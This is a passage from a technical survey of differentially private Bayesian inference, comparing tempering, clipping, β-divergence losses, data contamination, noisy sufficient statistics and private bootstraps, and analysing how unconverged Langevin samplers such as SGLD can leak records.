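Dimitrakakis and colleagues also study how many draws it takes to tell two datasets x and y apart with error probability β. Under their Lipschitz condition, they obtain

$$N\ge\frac{3}{4L\,\rho(x,y)}\log\frac1\beta$$

The theorem is worded as if this many draws were enough, but the proof shows that they are necessary. The attacker in the proof compares the observed distribution of draws with each posterior. The attacker can distinguish the posteriors only if they differ by more than the bound on the sampling error, √(3 log(1/β)/N), and the Lipschitz condition limits how much they can differ.

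The resulting minimum can be far too low. For example, an attacker might try to tell which of two blood-pressure readings, 2 mmHg apart, belongs to one of 1,600 patients, when the mean is restricted to between 90 and 150. At β = 5%, the formula gives a minimum of only five draws. The attacker would need about 970,000 draws to keep both error rates at 5%, according to the exact Gaussian calculation, which ignores the negligible effect of the restriction. The formula omits the number of patients, and with 1,600 of them, a 2 mmHg change in one reading barely changes the posterior.

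Dimitrakakis and colleagues suggest using Le Cam's method for an attacker who tries to reconstruct the data. The method turns the overlap between two posteriors into a minimum error. They do not calculate this minimum for particular models, but it is easy to calculate for the 100-record example. If an unknown record is either 0 or 1 and the attacker estimates it from one draw, the average error must be at least 0.48 in at least one of the two cases. With 1,000 draws, this minimum falls to 0.06.

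### Posterior files and ensembles

Researchers often publish a file of several thousand draws so that others can calculate their own intervals. With 4,000 independent draws from the blood-pressure posterior, an attacker who knows every other patient's reading can almost always tell whether the remaining patient's reading is 90 or 150. For readings 10 mmHg apart, the attacker correctly identifies 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.0% from one draw. The hospital would need 6.4 million patients for the file to be as private as one draw from a posterior based on 1,600 patients.

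In this model the hospital also doesn't need to release the file. It can publish a noisy mean and the posterior's standard deviation, which depends only on the number of patients and the assumed spread of readings. Anyone can then generate as many approximate draws as they like, widening the distribution slightly to allow for the noise. In linear regression, a large file reveals both the posterior's centre and, through the spread of the draws, the sums of squares and products of all patients' features. An attacker who knows everyone else's features can use these sums to work out the last patient's features up to a common sign.

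The calculation for N independent draws does not apply to a file of successive sampler states, because each step of the sampler may use the data again.

Releasing an ensemble of posterior draws carries the same privacy loss as releasing a file with the same number of draws. For the logistic regression on the Adult income data, one draw has ε = 1.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and an ensemble of ten has ε = 5.9. If the operator releases only the ensemble's averaged predictions, the same ε holds for any number of queries, as long as the ten members stay fixed. Replacing them with fresh draws each month would add the privacy loss of ten more draws each time, even if the training data never changed.

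## Changing the model or the data so that a draw is private

If an ordinary posterior draw leaks too much, the data holder can flatten the posterior, alter the records before fitting, or release something other than a draw from the exact posterior. These methods differ in what they guarantee and in whether the loss of accuracy shrinks as the dataset grows.

### Tempering

Tempering multiplies the log-likelihood by a number below one, which widens the posterior. Wang and colleagues use it to reach any chosen ε in a model whose log-likelihoods stay between −B and B. Their algorithm sets

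$$\rho=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{4B}\Big\}$$

and takes one draw from the distribution proportional to the posterior density raised to the power ρ. The scaled log-likelihoods stay between −ρB and ρB, so the 4B theorem gives the chosen ε. The algorithm also raises the prior to the power ρ, which makes no difference to the guarantee because the theorem holds for any prior.

Scaling the log-likelihood doesn't move its peak, but in large datasets it multiplies the posterior variance by 4B/ε. Wang and colleagues show that a draw from this tempered posterior has 1 + 4B/ε times the variance of the best estimator, compared with twice the variance for an ordinary draw.

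For the logistic regression with scores between −3 and 3, B is about 3.05. To reach ε = 1, the hospital needs ρ = 0.082, which gives the draw 13.2 times the variance of the best estimator. That loses as much accuracy as discarding 92% of the patients. With the tighter calculation, which gave ε = 6 for the ordinary draw, the hospital can use ρ = 1/6, and the draw has 7 times the variance of the best estimator.

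Foulds and colleagues point out that the tempered posterior stays flatter than the ordinary one by the same factor, however many records there are. Tempering can still compete with other private methods. Wang and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to two standard datasets, Abalone and Adult, and their draws classified records more accurately than objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the function that the fit minimises.

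Jewson, Ghalebikesabi and Holmes (2023) note in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling* that tempering cannot give Gaussian regression a pure guarantee, because multiplying an unbounded log-likelihood by a small number leaves it unbounded. Tempering can still help when δ is positive. In the blood-pressure model with 1,600 patients and clipped readings, weighting the log-likelihood by 1/4 doubles the posterior standard deviation and lowers ε from 0.53 to 0.26 at δ = 10⁻⁶. It also raises the draw's variance from twice to five times that of the average.

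Jewson and colleagues also describe a rule from Minami and colleagues for models whose log-likelihood is concave in θ and changes by at most L when θ moves by one unit. The weight on the log-likelihood is

$$w=\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+2\log(1/\delta)}}$$

where m is the minimum curvature of the log-prior, or 1/τ² for a Gaussian prior of variance τ². For logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1 and τ = 1, reaching ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ takes a weight of 0.10. The variance factor is then about 11, and the hospital does not have to limit the scores.

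### Clipping, truncation and stronger priors

Clipping limits how far apart two records can be. In a Gaussian model, this limits how steeply the log-ratio of neighbouring posterior densities changes with θ, so halving the permitted range halves the maximum separation between the posteriors.

Clipping introduces bias. Suppose the patients' true mean blood pressure is 130 mmHg with a standard deviation of 15. Clipping readings to between 90 and 150 changes more high readings than low ones and lowers the average by about 0.6 mmHg. With 1,600 patients, this bias is slightly larger than the draw's standard error of 0.53 mmHg, and adding more patients does not reduce it.

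The hospital must also choose the range without looking at the readings, or with a separate private procedure. If it used the smallest and largest readings in its data, one patient with an extreme reading could change the range for everyone. Jewson and colleagues give the same warning about scaling data to fit a bound.

Truncation restricts θ rather than the records, removing the parameter values at which the log-ratio becomes extreme. This is essential for yes/no answers. If the model keeps the probability of a "yes" between a and 1 − a, an ordinary draw has ε = 2 log((1 − a)/a). Tempering the draw to ε = 1 makes its variance 3.8 times the best estimator's for a = 20%, 10 times for a = 1% and 15 times for a = 0.1%. The variance therefore grows fairly slowly as the limits widen, but if a is zero, no amount of tempering gives pure privacy.

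A stronger prior narrows the range of θ over which the log-ratio can vary, but leaves the log-ratio itself unchanged. In the logistic example, a prior standard deviation of 0.10 without tempering gives the same guarantee as a prior standard deviation of 1 with a likelihood weight of 0.10.

Such a tight prior pulls the coefficients towards zero. With 10,000 patients, 30 evenly spread features and predicted risks near 50%, the data and the prior carry similar weight, so the coefficients shrink by about half. With a million patients, they shrink by only about 1%. The tight prior is the better choice in a large enough dataset because its bias fades, while the extra variance from tempering remains. This does not hold for a feature that only a few patients have, because the data never outweigh the prior on its coefficient.

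### A bounded loss in place of the log-likelihood

The log-likelihood of a record falls without limit as its probability approaches zero, which is why unusual records can have so much influence. Jewson and colleagues replace the negative log-likelihood with a loss based on the β-divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions:

$$\ell_\beta(x,\theta)=-\frac{p(x\mid\theta)^{\beta-1}}{\beta-1}+\frac1\beta\int p(t\mid\theta)^{\beta}\,dt,\qquad \beta>1$$

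The draw comes from the distribution proportional to the prior times exp(−total loss). As p(x | θ) approaches zero, the first term of the loss approaches zero instead of infinity. Because of the integral in the loss, the draw still converges to the true parameters when the model is correct. As β approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary Bayesian inference.

If the model never gives a record a probability or density above M, swapping one record changes the loss at any θ by at most M^(β−1)/(β − 1). The two-factor proof for bounded likelihoods then gives a pure guarantee with

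$$\varepsilon=\frac{2M^{\beta-1}}{\beta-1}$$

This requires only an upper limit on the probability, so the features and the coefficients can take any value. For a yes/no diagnosis, M is 1 and ε is 2/(β − 1), so the hospital gets ε = 6 with β = 1.33 and ε = 1 with β = 3. The same values apply to a neural network that predicts the diagnosis.

The loss of accuracy depends on how common the disease is. If every patient has the same risk p, the large-sample variance of a draw with β = 3 works out as

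$$1+\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

times the best possible. That is 5 at a risk of 50%, 12 at 10% and 102 at 1%. The bounded loss gives little weight to records that the model finds improbable, and when a disease is rare, the patients who have it are exactly those records. At ε = 1, this method beats the tempered logistic regression for common conditions but does much worse for rare ones.

In Gaussian regression, the density has an upper limit as long as the model keeps the residual standard deviation above some value s. The guarantee is then

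$$\varepsilon=\frac{2}{(\beta-1)\,(\sqrt{2\pi}\,s)^{\beta-1}}$$

If no natural lower limit exists, the analyst can create one by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the outcomes. The blood pressure mistyped as 1,200, which shifted the ordinary posterior a long way, has almost no effect on this fit because the reading's density is practically zero at every plausible θ.

This ε depends on the units of measurement. With β = 1.5 and a known standard deviation of 15 mmHg, estimating a mean gives ε = 0.65, and the draw's variance is about 12 times the best possible. In centimetres of mercury, the same β gives ε = 2.1 and a variance 4.8 times the best possible. Changing the units changes the weight of the data relative to the prior, so it acts as tempering. Analysts should therefore compare settings by ε and accuracy, not by β.

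Jewson and colleagues compared their β-divergence method with tempering under Minami's rule and with adding noise to the fitted coefficients. They ran logistic regressions on simulated and public datasets, scaling all features to between 0 and 1 because the other methods require bounded features. On the simulated data, the β-divergence draws estimated the coefficients with the smallest error as the number of records grew, and their advantage was largest at high ε. On the public datasets, they were nearly as accurate as draws from the same method without a privacy requirement.

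They also trained a neural network with one layer of 10 hidden units to predict a numerical outcome. The main alternative, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, adds noise to every training step. It did better than the β-divergence method on small datasets and worse on large ones. Its guarantee covers the actual training run, whereas the β-divergence guarantee covers only an exact draw, which nobody can take from a neural network's posterior. The β-divergence loss is also generally not convex, so it is hard to prove how long a sampler must run to get close to an exact draw.

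To test for leakage, Jewson and colleagues attacked logistic regressions fitted to pairs of two-record datasets, which they chose to make the attack as strong as possible. They then compared each method's attack success with its error on a simulated dataset of 1,000 records. At the same attack success rate, the β-divergence draw generally had the lowest error.

When the model is wrong, the β-divergence posterior concentrates around different parameter values than the ordinary posterior does. This may be an improvement if a few bad records are the problem, but it is a drawback for an analyst who wants the standard estimate.

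### Contaminating the data

Hu and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of their paper, make the records themselves noisy. They replace each record, with probability p, by a random value from a heavy-tailed density g, and then fit the mixture

$$k_p(x\mid\theta)=(1-p)\,f(x\mid\theta)+p\,g(x)$$

where f is the original model. Both p and g are public. For a reading far from any plausible mean, almost all of the mixture's density comes from g, which does not involve θ. The likelihood of that reading is then nearly the same at every θ, so a draw reveals almost nothing about it. The records and the parameters can both be unbounded.

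The proof splits the parameter space at a radius ψ around the true parameters. Nearly all of the posterior lies inside this radius, and δ accounts for the small remainder. Inside, the log-ratio varies by an amount roughly proportional to ψ(1 − p)/p, which determines ε. As records accumulate, ψ shrinks. If p also shrinks, but more slowly than ψ, then ε and δ both approach zero. In the limit, the data are as informative about θ in the mixture model as in the original model, so the hospital gets full privacy without losing accuracy.

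Datasets of realistic size are far from that limit. Hu and colleagues set p to n^(−1/8) in their experiments, which replaces 42% of 1,000 records, 32% of 10,000 and 26% of 50,000. They acknowledge that the theorem typically needs an unrealistically large dataset, so they estimate ε by simulation instead. In a model of a single mean, the estimates of ε were 2.85 for 100 records, 0.94 for 1,000, 0.32 for 10,000 and 0.18 for 50,000. They set δ to 1/(10n), which is rather high by the usual standard because it is only ten times smaller than 1/n.

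They then compared the method with two specialised algorithms for private means, using readings that had a standard deviation of 8 and could lie anywhere in an interval 600 units wide. CoinPress, which repeatedly narrows down where the mean lies, was the most accurate when well tuned. The other algorithm clips the data at privately estimated quantiles and releases a noisy average. With at least 1,000 records, a contaminated posterior draw was about as accurate as this second algorithm.

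Two features of this comparison favour contamination. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the conversion between privacy definitions meant that the other methods had to meet a stricter privacy standard. The replacement values also came from a distribution, g, centred on the true mean, which a real analyst would not know. An analyst who centred g on an estimate from the same records would have to protect that estimate too.

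Contamination cut the estimated ε of a logistic regression by a factor of about four, but it raised ε in a regression with heavy-tailed Cauchy errors. In that regression, the log-ratio was already bounded, and the ordinary posterior narrowed faster than the contaminated one.

The main weakness of the contamination theorem is that it covers only pairs of neighbouring datasets drawn at random from the contaminated model, rather than every pair, and it holds with a probability that approaches one as the dataset grows. In the simulations, each reported ε is the 99th percentile over 1,000 simulated datasets, so about one dataset in a hundred would exceed it. If a clerk entered a hundred readings in the wrong units, the model would practically never have produced the resulting dataset, so the theorem would not guarantee privacy for the patients in it.

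### Adding noise to sufficient statistics

For exponential-family models, Foulds and colleagues add Laplace noise to the totals that determine the posterior (the sufficient statistics), correct any impossible values such as negative counts, and compute the posterior from the result. The noise scale is the largest change one record can make to the totals, divided by ε. The data holder can then release any number of draws, or the whole posterior, with no further privacy loss.

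In the blood-pressure model with readings clipped to between 90 and 150, replacing one patient's reading changes the total by at most 60 mmHg. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 85 mmHg on the total, or 0.053 mmHg on the average of 1,600 patients. The average has a standard error of 0.375 mmHg, so the noise adds only 2% to its variance. The privacy guarantee is pure (δ = 0), unlike the guarantee for an ordinary draw from this model.

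The method can be more efficient than a tempered draw because the noise stays the same size while the totals grow. Foulds and colleagues prove that, in large datasets, a draw from the noisy posterior has twice the best estimator's variance, the same as an ordinary draw. The variance of the noisy posterior's mean approaches that of the best estimator as the dataset grows. Suppose 100,000 people answer a yes/no question, the true rate is 10% and ε = 0.1. A draw from the noisy posterior then has about 2.1 times the best estimator's variance, while a tempered draw, with the rate limited to between 5% and 95%, has 60 times the best estimator's variance.

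The tempered draw can do better in tiny datasets, where the noise is large relative to the counts. In a simulation by Foulds and colleagues with the same rate, limits and ε, it did better only up to about 10 records.

*Efficient differentially private learning improves drug sensitivity prediction* (2016) proves that, for bounded Gaussian data, the error from Laplace noise shrinks as 1/n, while sampling error shrinks as 1/√n. *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data* (2017) extends the result to Gaussian noise and proves that no private estimate in an exponential family can approach the non-private one faster than 1/n. In the drug-sensitivity paper's proof, the noise on each of d coordinates has scale 2Bd/ε, where B limits the size of a record, so wide limits or many coordinates still require more data.

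Foulds and colleagues compared noisy statistics with a tempered sampler on military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan that WikiLeaks had published. They fitted hidden Markov models, in which each region moves between a few unobserved states from month to month. The sampler needed 200 rounds. With noisy statistics, all the privacy loss occurred once, before the first round. The tempered sampler has the stated ε only if it has converged. Otherwise, its worst-case ε is 400 times as large. Models fitted with noisy statistics predicted held-out reports better for Iraq, where a typical region had 972 reports per month. The two methods did about equally well for Afghanistan, where a typical region had 58.

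Treating noisy totals as exact makes the error bars too narrow. *Large-Sample Bayesian Approximations for Privatized Data* (Awan, Chen and Molinari, 2026) corrects this by first drawing a plausible value of the true total given the noisy one, then drawing θ from the posterior given that value. The paper proves that approximating both steps is valid in large samples. In its analysis of home ownership in US survey data, treating the noisy totals as exact led to wrong conclusions.

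The main restriction is that the model must have bounded sufficient statistics. Ordinary linear regression meets this requirement if the data are clipped, but logistic regression and neural networks do not, because their posteriors are not determined by a short list of totals.

### Private estimates of the whole posterior

In *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026), Chen, Ding, Majid and McKelvie argue that the true posterior is not private in many natural settings, including mean estimation and linear regression. They also object that a single draw is of little use to someone who wants to carry the full uncertainty into a later analysis. They therefore build a private description of the posterior that can produce any number of draws.

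For a Gaussian mean with a Gaussian prior and known variances, the posterior's spread does not depend on the records, so the algorithm has to protect only the posterior mean, which is the average of the records pulled slightly towards the prior mean. It relies on the known result that one can construct a private estimator from a robust one, meaning an estimator that barely changes when someone corrupts a small fraction of the records. The ordinary average is not robust, so the algorithm has to recover the average of the uncorrupted records.

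With d coordinates, n records of variance 1 and a prior about as informative as the data, the typical sampling error is √(d/n). Privacy adds an error of about

$$\frac{d^{3/4}}{\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{3/4}}+\frac{d}{\varepsilon n}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. For 30 coordinates, 10,000 records and ε = 1, the sampling error is 0.055 and the two privacy terms are 0.013 and 0.003. An algorithm with unlimited computing time can avoid the larger term. The paper gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can, based on a standard conjecture about which statistical problems are computationally hard. It proves similar results for linear regression with Gaussian features.

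The privacy guarantee is pure and holds for every dataset, without clipping the records. Only the accuracy depends on the data following the model. This seems better than the contamination method, where a wrong model can undermine privacy as well. However, the efficient version is complex because it solves large optimisation problems from the sum-of-squares hierarchy, and the hidden constants could matter a great deal at realistic sample sizes.

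*Private Generative Bootstrap via Blocking* (Sohn and Ročková, 2026) does not use a likelihood. It starts from the Bayesian bootstrap, which makes each draw by giving the records random weights that add up to one and refitting the estimate. In the ordinary version, a single record can receive almost all of the weight.

Their method randomly divides the records into equal blocks and gives each block a weight, which is split equally among its members. With 1,600 patients in 20 blocks, no patient can have a weight above 1/80. This limit alone does not make the refits private, because a sufficiently extreme record still shifts the result noticeably. They therefore train a neural network to turn block weights into estimates, adding Gaussian noise during training so that the finished network has an (ε, δ) privacy guarantee. Feeding it new random weights is post-processing, so further draws cause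 no additional privacy loss.

The privacy calculation accounts for the fact that most block weights are far below their maximum. With 20 blocks, this makes the leading term of the required noise about 14 times smaller than if every weight were at its maximum. The guarantee also needs a limit on each record's loss gradient, which the analyst can enforce by clipping.

Using few blocks makes the draws too similar to one another. Sohn and Ročková correct this by making the block weights more variable. Their formula depends only on the numbers of records and blocks, so the correction does not weaken the privacy guarantee. With a fixed number of blocks S, an error proportional to 1/√S remains. They applied the method to the effect of schooling on earnings and to quantiles of birth weight, where a single trained network covered many quantiles. Its error bars were competitive, and in common settings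 it improved on private Bayesian methods that need a full model of the data.

### The methods compared

In the table, "best" means the variance of the best non-private estimator in a large dataset.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempering | Pure ε, one draw | Bounded log-likelihood, exact draw | 1 + 4B/ε times best, at any dataset size |
| Clipping records | (ε, δ) for a Gaussian mean, stronger with more records | Range chosen without using the data | Bias that more data do not remove |
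| Truncating parameters | Pure ε for yes/no and similar models | True value within the limits | No values outside the limits, and a higher ε for wider limits |
| Stronger prior | Rényi or (ε, δ), depending on the model | Bounded features in logistic regression | Bias towards the prior, fading as data accumulate |
| β-divergence loss | Pure ε, one draw | Bounded density, exact draw | Wider posterior, severe for rare outcomes at low ε |
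| Contamination | (ε, δ) with high probability over datasets | Data follow the contaminated model | 42% of records replaced at n = 1,000 |
| Noisy sufficient statistics | Pure ε, unlimited draws | Exponential family, bounded statistics | Noise that becomes negligible in large datasets |
| Private posterior mean | Pure ε, unlimited draws | Gaussian model, needed for accuracy only | Small extra error, heavy computation |
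| Private generative bootstrap | (ε, δ), unlimited draws | Bounded or clipped gradients | Training noise and error from blocking |

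## Samplers that stop before they reach the posterior

The guarantees for bounded likelihoods, tempering and the β-divergence loss, as well as the Rényi formulas, all assume an exact draw from the posterior. For most models, people release the last state of an MCMC run instead. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how far that state's distribution is from the posterior.

### How much privacy an approximate draw keeps

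Let β be the total variation distance between the sampler's output and the posterior (their largest disagreement about the probability of any set). Wang and colleagues showed how a pure guarantee carries over to an approximate draw, and Bertazzi and colleagues extended the result to guarantees with a positive δ. If the posterior is (ε, δ)-private and the sampler is within β of it on every dataset, the sampler's output is (ε, δ′)-private with

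$$\delta'=\delta+\beta\,(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$$

The proof has three steps. On dataset D, the sampler gives any set at most β more probability than the posterior does. The posterior's privacy guarantee bounds the set's posterior probability under D by e^ε times its posterior probability under D′, plus δ. Replacing the posterior with the sampler on D′ adds another β, multiplied by e^ε.

The blood-pressure draw from 1,600 patients has ε = 0.53 at δ = 10⁻⁶. If a sampler is within 1% of this posterior, δ rises to 0.027, which is far too high because it is 43 times one over the number of patients. To add no more than 10⁻⁶ to δ, the sampler must be within 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ of the posterior. For the logistic regression with ε = 6, the factor e^ε + 1 is 404, so the sampler must be within 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

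Some increase in δ is unavoidable. Suppose a sampler starts at the best fit to the data and, with probability β, never leaves it. When that happens, it releases an exact function of the records, so δ must be at least about β. Nobody could find this fault by testing, because at β = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ it would appear about once in 400 million runs. The bound on β must therefore be proved and, like the bound for long-run averages, it must hold for every possible dataset.

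Samplers with a fixed step size have a further problem, which is that their distance from the posterior never falls to zero. On a Gaussian posterior with variance s², plain Langevin dynamics with step size h settles into a Gaussian with the right centre but with variance

$$\frac{s^2}{1-h/(4s^2)}$$

When the step size h is s²/100, the variance is 0.25% too large and β levels off at about 0.0006. In the blood-pressure model, this adds 0.0016 to δ, which is more than one over the number of patients. Reducing this increase to 10⁻⁶ requires a step size of about six millionths of s² and roughly five million steps, even though the model has only one parameter.

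Yet the sampler in this example hides a patient slightly better than the posterior does, because its long-run output is a slightly wider Gaussian with the same centre. The formula for δ′ covers the worst thing any sampler could do with probability β, so it can greatly overstate the privacy risk from a particular sampler.

### A sampler cannot rescue a leaky posterior

In the other direction, Bertazzi and colleagues also proved that if a sampler's output stays (ε, δ)-private however many steps it runs, and its distance from the posterior shrinks to zero, then the posterior is (ε, δ)-private too. A sampler that converges to a non-private posterior must therefore stop being private at some point. This is because if some set of parameter values violates the privacy inequality under the two posteriors, the sampler's probabilities for that set approach the posteriors' probabilities, so after enough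 steps they violate it as well.

A sampler can stay private only by staying away from such a posterior. Suppose the posterior violates (ε, δ)-privacy, but the sampler's state after n steps satisfies it with a smaller δₙ. Then on at least one dataset the distance between them exceeds

$$\frac{\delta-\delta_n}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

In the unclipped blood-pressure model, the reading mistyped as 1,200 moves the posterior's centre by 1.8 standard deviations. At ε = 1, this pair of posteriors alone requires δ to be at least 0.44. A sampler with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ must therefore be at least 0.12 in total variation distance from the posterior on either the correct dataset or the mistyped one. It then gets the probability of some range of mean blood pressures wrong by at least 12 percentage points, which is enough to make a credible interval unreliable.

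The result is much weaker at high ε. At ε = 6, its lower bound on the distance is never above 0.0025. Bertazzi and colleagues conclude that analysts should design the model and the sampler together, starting from a posterior that is itself private.

### A private posterior with a leaking sampler

A private posterior is therefore necessary but not sufficient. In *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?*, Heller and Fetaya (2021) constructed a model whose posterior is as private as desired, but the state of an SGLD run partway to that posterior has almost no privacy.

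The model is a one-parameter regression, y = θx + noise, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior on the slope θ centred on zero. In the first dataset, all n records are identical, with x = x_h and y = c·x_h, so they lie on a line of slope c. The second dataset replaces one of them with a record that has half the x and half the y. The new record lies on the same line and supports the same slope, so the posterior hardly changes.

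The sampler draws its starting point from the prior, shuffles the records once, and then goes through them repeatedly in that order, using one record per step. In the main example, with 17,864,389 records, a posterior draw is (0.5, 0.001)-private, but the sampler's state after 48 passes is not even (38, 0.001)-private.

To prove this, Heller and Fetaya consider the set of all slopes above the first run's mean. The state lands in this set half the time on the first dataset, but with probability below 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ on the second. Even an ε of 38, which allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶, is too small to cover this difference.

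The leak occurs because the two runs converge at different speeds. A record's pull on the slope is proportional to x², and the replacement record pulls a quarter as hard as the original. Both runs move toward nearly the same point, but the run with the replacement falls slightly further behind on each pass. An earlier version of the paper gives a smaller example with 267,909 records at x = 1.8, a slope of 900,502, a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 2. Each pass closes about 27% of the remaining distance, and the second run's remaining distance grows relative to the first's by slightly less than one part in a million per pass.

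| Passes | Distance left to the posterior's centre | Gap between the two runs | Standard deviation of each run | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 661,000 | 0.57 | 1.04 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 41,000 | 0.36 | 0.065 | 5.5 |
| 21 | 1,400 | 0.025 | 0.0024 | 10.4 |
| 30 | 86 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 3.9 | 0.00014 | 0.0011 | 0.13 |

The lag is tiny compared with the remaining distance to the posterior, but an attacker compares it with the random spread of the state. That spread starts at the width of the prior and shrinks at the same rate as the remaining distance. The lag builds up with every pass, so the gap between the two runs keeps growing when measured in standard deviations. Once nearly all the remaining spread comes from the injected noise, the spread stops shrinking, and the gap fades as both runs reach the posterior. At 21 passes, an attacker who puts a threshold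 halfway between the two means is wrong about once in ten million attempts.

The random batches have little to do with this. Plain Langevin dynamics, which uses all the records at every step, has the same lag.

The general theorem comes from letting the slope grow with the dataset. The posterior's Rényi bound grows in proportion to c²/n³, and the smallest ε that the unfinished run satisfies grows in proportion to c²/n². If c grows faster than n but more slowly than n^1.5, the posterior's bound goes to zero while the unfinished run's ε goes to infinity. Therefore, for any ε and any larger ε′, there is a regression whose posterior satisfies ε but for which SGLD, stopped at the wrong step, does not satisfy ε′.

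### How much the example depends on its set-up

The starting point is extremely far from the true slope. In the smaller example, the prior has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the true slope is about 637,000 prior standard deviations from zero. No analyst would choose that prior for those data. The largest gap between the runs is proportional to this distance. If the slope were ten prior standard deviations from zero, the gap would peak at 0.00016 standard deviations instead of 10.4.

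The privacy of the posterior also depends on knowing the slope in advance. The proof requires every person's ratio y/x to lie within n^γ of c for some γ below one half. In the smaller example, every ratio must lie within about 3.5 of 900,502. An analyst who knew this could start the sampler at 900,502, and the two runs would never be more than a hundredth of a standard deviation apart.

A milder version of the lag can occur in a reasonable model. Suppose plain Langevin dynamics starts from a fixed public value at which the model misses each of 100 identical records by ten noise standard deviations. Moving one record halfway along the line separates the runs with and without the change by up to 0.30 standard deviations, while the two posteriors are almost the same under a weak prior. At the point of greatest separation, an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate would identify 2.1% of members.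 Early in a run, the model fits every record poorly, so each one affects the parameters as strongly as an outlier would.

The example also requires unclipped gradients. If the sampler clips each record's gradient to a fixed length, the ordinary record and its replacement have gradients of the same length while the run is far away, so no lag builds up. But a clipped sampler might never reach the posterior. With gradients clipped to length 1 in the smaller example, the prior's pull towards zero would balance the pull of all 267,909 records at a slope of about 536,000, well short of the posterior.

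The step size matters less. The proof uses one particular small value, but choosing another small value changes when the gap peaks and hardly affects its height, as long as the sampler takes at least one full pass over the data to approach the posterior.

After 21 passes, the slope is still changing by hundreds per pass, so anyone watching the run would see that it had not converged. But the slope is already within 0.2% of its final value, so someone who checked only predictive accuracy might stop too early. Running longer removes the leak, because after roughly 115 passes both runs are so close to their posteriors that the total variation bound adds only about 10⁻⁶ to δ.

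### Cleaning the data first

Heller and Fetaya acknowledge that assuming the analyst roughly knows the slope is unnatural, and they replace the assumption with a propose-test-release step. In this general method, the analyst proposes a limit on how much one record can affect the result, privately tests whether the limit holds for the data, and releases a result only if it does.

The procedure clips x to a fixed range and discards records whose ratio y/x is very large. It then computes a weighted average of the remaining ratios, adds Laplace noise, and keeps only the records whose ratios are close to the noisy average. If a noisy count shows that too few records remain, it returns nothing. Otherwise it draws one sample from the posterior given the cleaned data. With an exact draw, the procedure is (5ε, 2δ)-private. If SGLD replaces the exact draw, the number of steps can be chosen for each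 dataset size so that no fixed ε works for all sizes, for any δ below 1/6.

This removes the prior knowledge from the assumptions, but only in the limit of enormous datasets. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the settings in the proof would make the size test reject any dataset with fewer than about 10¹⁵⁰ records, though other settings would greatly reduce that number. An easy repair is to start the sampler at the private estimate of the slope that the procedure has already computed. This would need no further access to the data. It would also remove nearly all of the starting distance, because the noise in the estimate grows like n^0.25, while the slope in the proof grows like n^1.15.

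### The test on a neural network

Heller and Fetaya also attacked SGLD on LeNet5, a small image classifier, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They built a neighbouring dataset by replacing one image with a slightly altered version that networks trained without it misclassify. They trained many networks on each dataset and recorded the probabilities each network gave to two labels on both the original and the altered image, four per network. They fitted a linear classifier to 500 networks and used it to predict which dataset each of another 500 had been trained on.

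The guesses give a lower bound on ε at 90% confidence. With 500 test networks, the method cannot prove an ε above 4.89, however bad the leak is. The paper also overstates how serious weak results are by equating an ε of 0.95 with an attack that is right 90% of the time. Such an attack implies an ε of at least 2.2, which is the natural logarithm of nine, whereas 0.95 is its base-10 logarithm.

The attack exposed a leak in ordinary SGLD but found none when the sampler clipped each gradient to a length of 0.2. Clipping lowered the network's best accuracy by about 8 percentage points, to 90.6%. The comparison is not quite even because the clipped test used only 200 networks for fitting and 200 for testing.

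The experiment shows that an unclipped SGLD run can expose an unusual record, but it can't establish whether stopping early was the cause, because nobody can sample the network's exact posterior to compare. An image chosen because other networks misclassify it might well leak from an exact draw too.

### What the counterexample rules out

The counterexample shows that SGLD is not always private partway through a run. Wang and colleagues had given one guarantee for a limited number of noisy steps and another for a run close to convergence, which had suggested that the stage in between would be safe as well. No formula can derive an ε for an unfinished run from the posterior's ε alone. It would also need information about the model, the data or the sampler.

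The counterexample does not show that unfinished runs usually leak more than exact draws, and the size of the starting distance it needs suggests that the effect is often small. It also does not contradict guarantees that rely on limiting each record's gradient and counting the privacy loss of every step. It falls outside those guarantees because its squared error has unbounded gradients. The private version of SGLD that Wang and colleagues proposed has such a guarantee, which holds whether or not the sampler converges.

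### Waiting for convergence

For some models, the analyst can run the sampler for long enough. Wang and colleagues cite a result that an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the posterior in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided the posterior is close to log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere. The hospital's logistic regression with a Gaussian prior is of this type, so proving convergence is a realistic way to make its draw private.

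Approximate sampling from a posterior is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every model. The difficulty can depend on a single parameter. In latent Dirichlet allocation, which models the topics in a collection of documents, approximate sampling is easy when a parameter that controls how evenly documents mix topics is above one, and NP-hard when it is below one.

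For neural networks, whose posteriors have many peaks, the known bounds are too slow to use. Heller and Fetaya quote one from Ma and colleagues (2019) for posteriors that are log-concave only outside a region of radius R. The number of steps needed to get within β is proportional to

$$e^{32LR^2}\,\frac{d}{\beta^2}$$

where d is the number of parameters and L measures how quickly the gradient of the log-posterior can change. With L and R both equal to one, the exponential alone is about 8 × 10¹³. For 30 parameters and the β of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ that ε = 1 requires, the expression comes to about 3 × 10²⁸ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take a trillion years.

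This is an upper bound, and a real sampler may converge much sooner. But a hospital cannot base a privacy guarantee on unproven convergence, so for a neural network the guarantee has to come from the noise in the steps the sampler actually takes.

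## Counting privacy loss over the steps of a Langevin sampler

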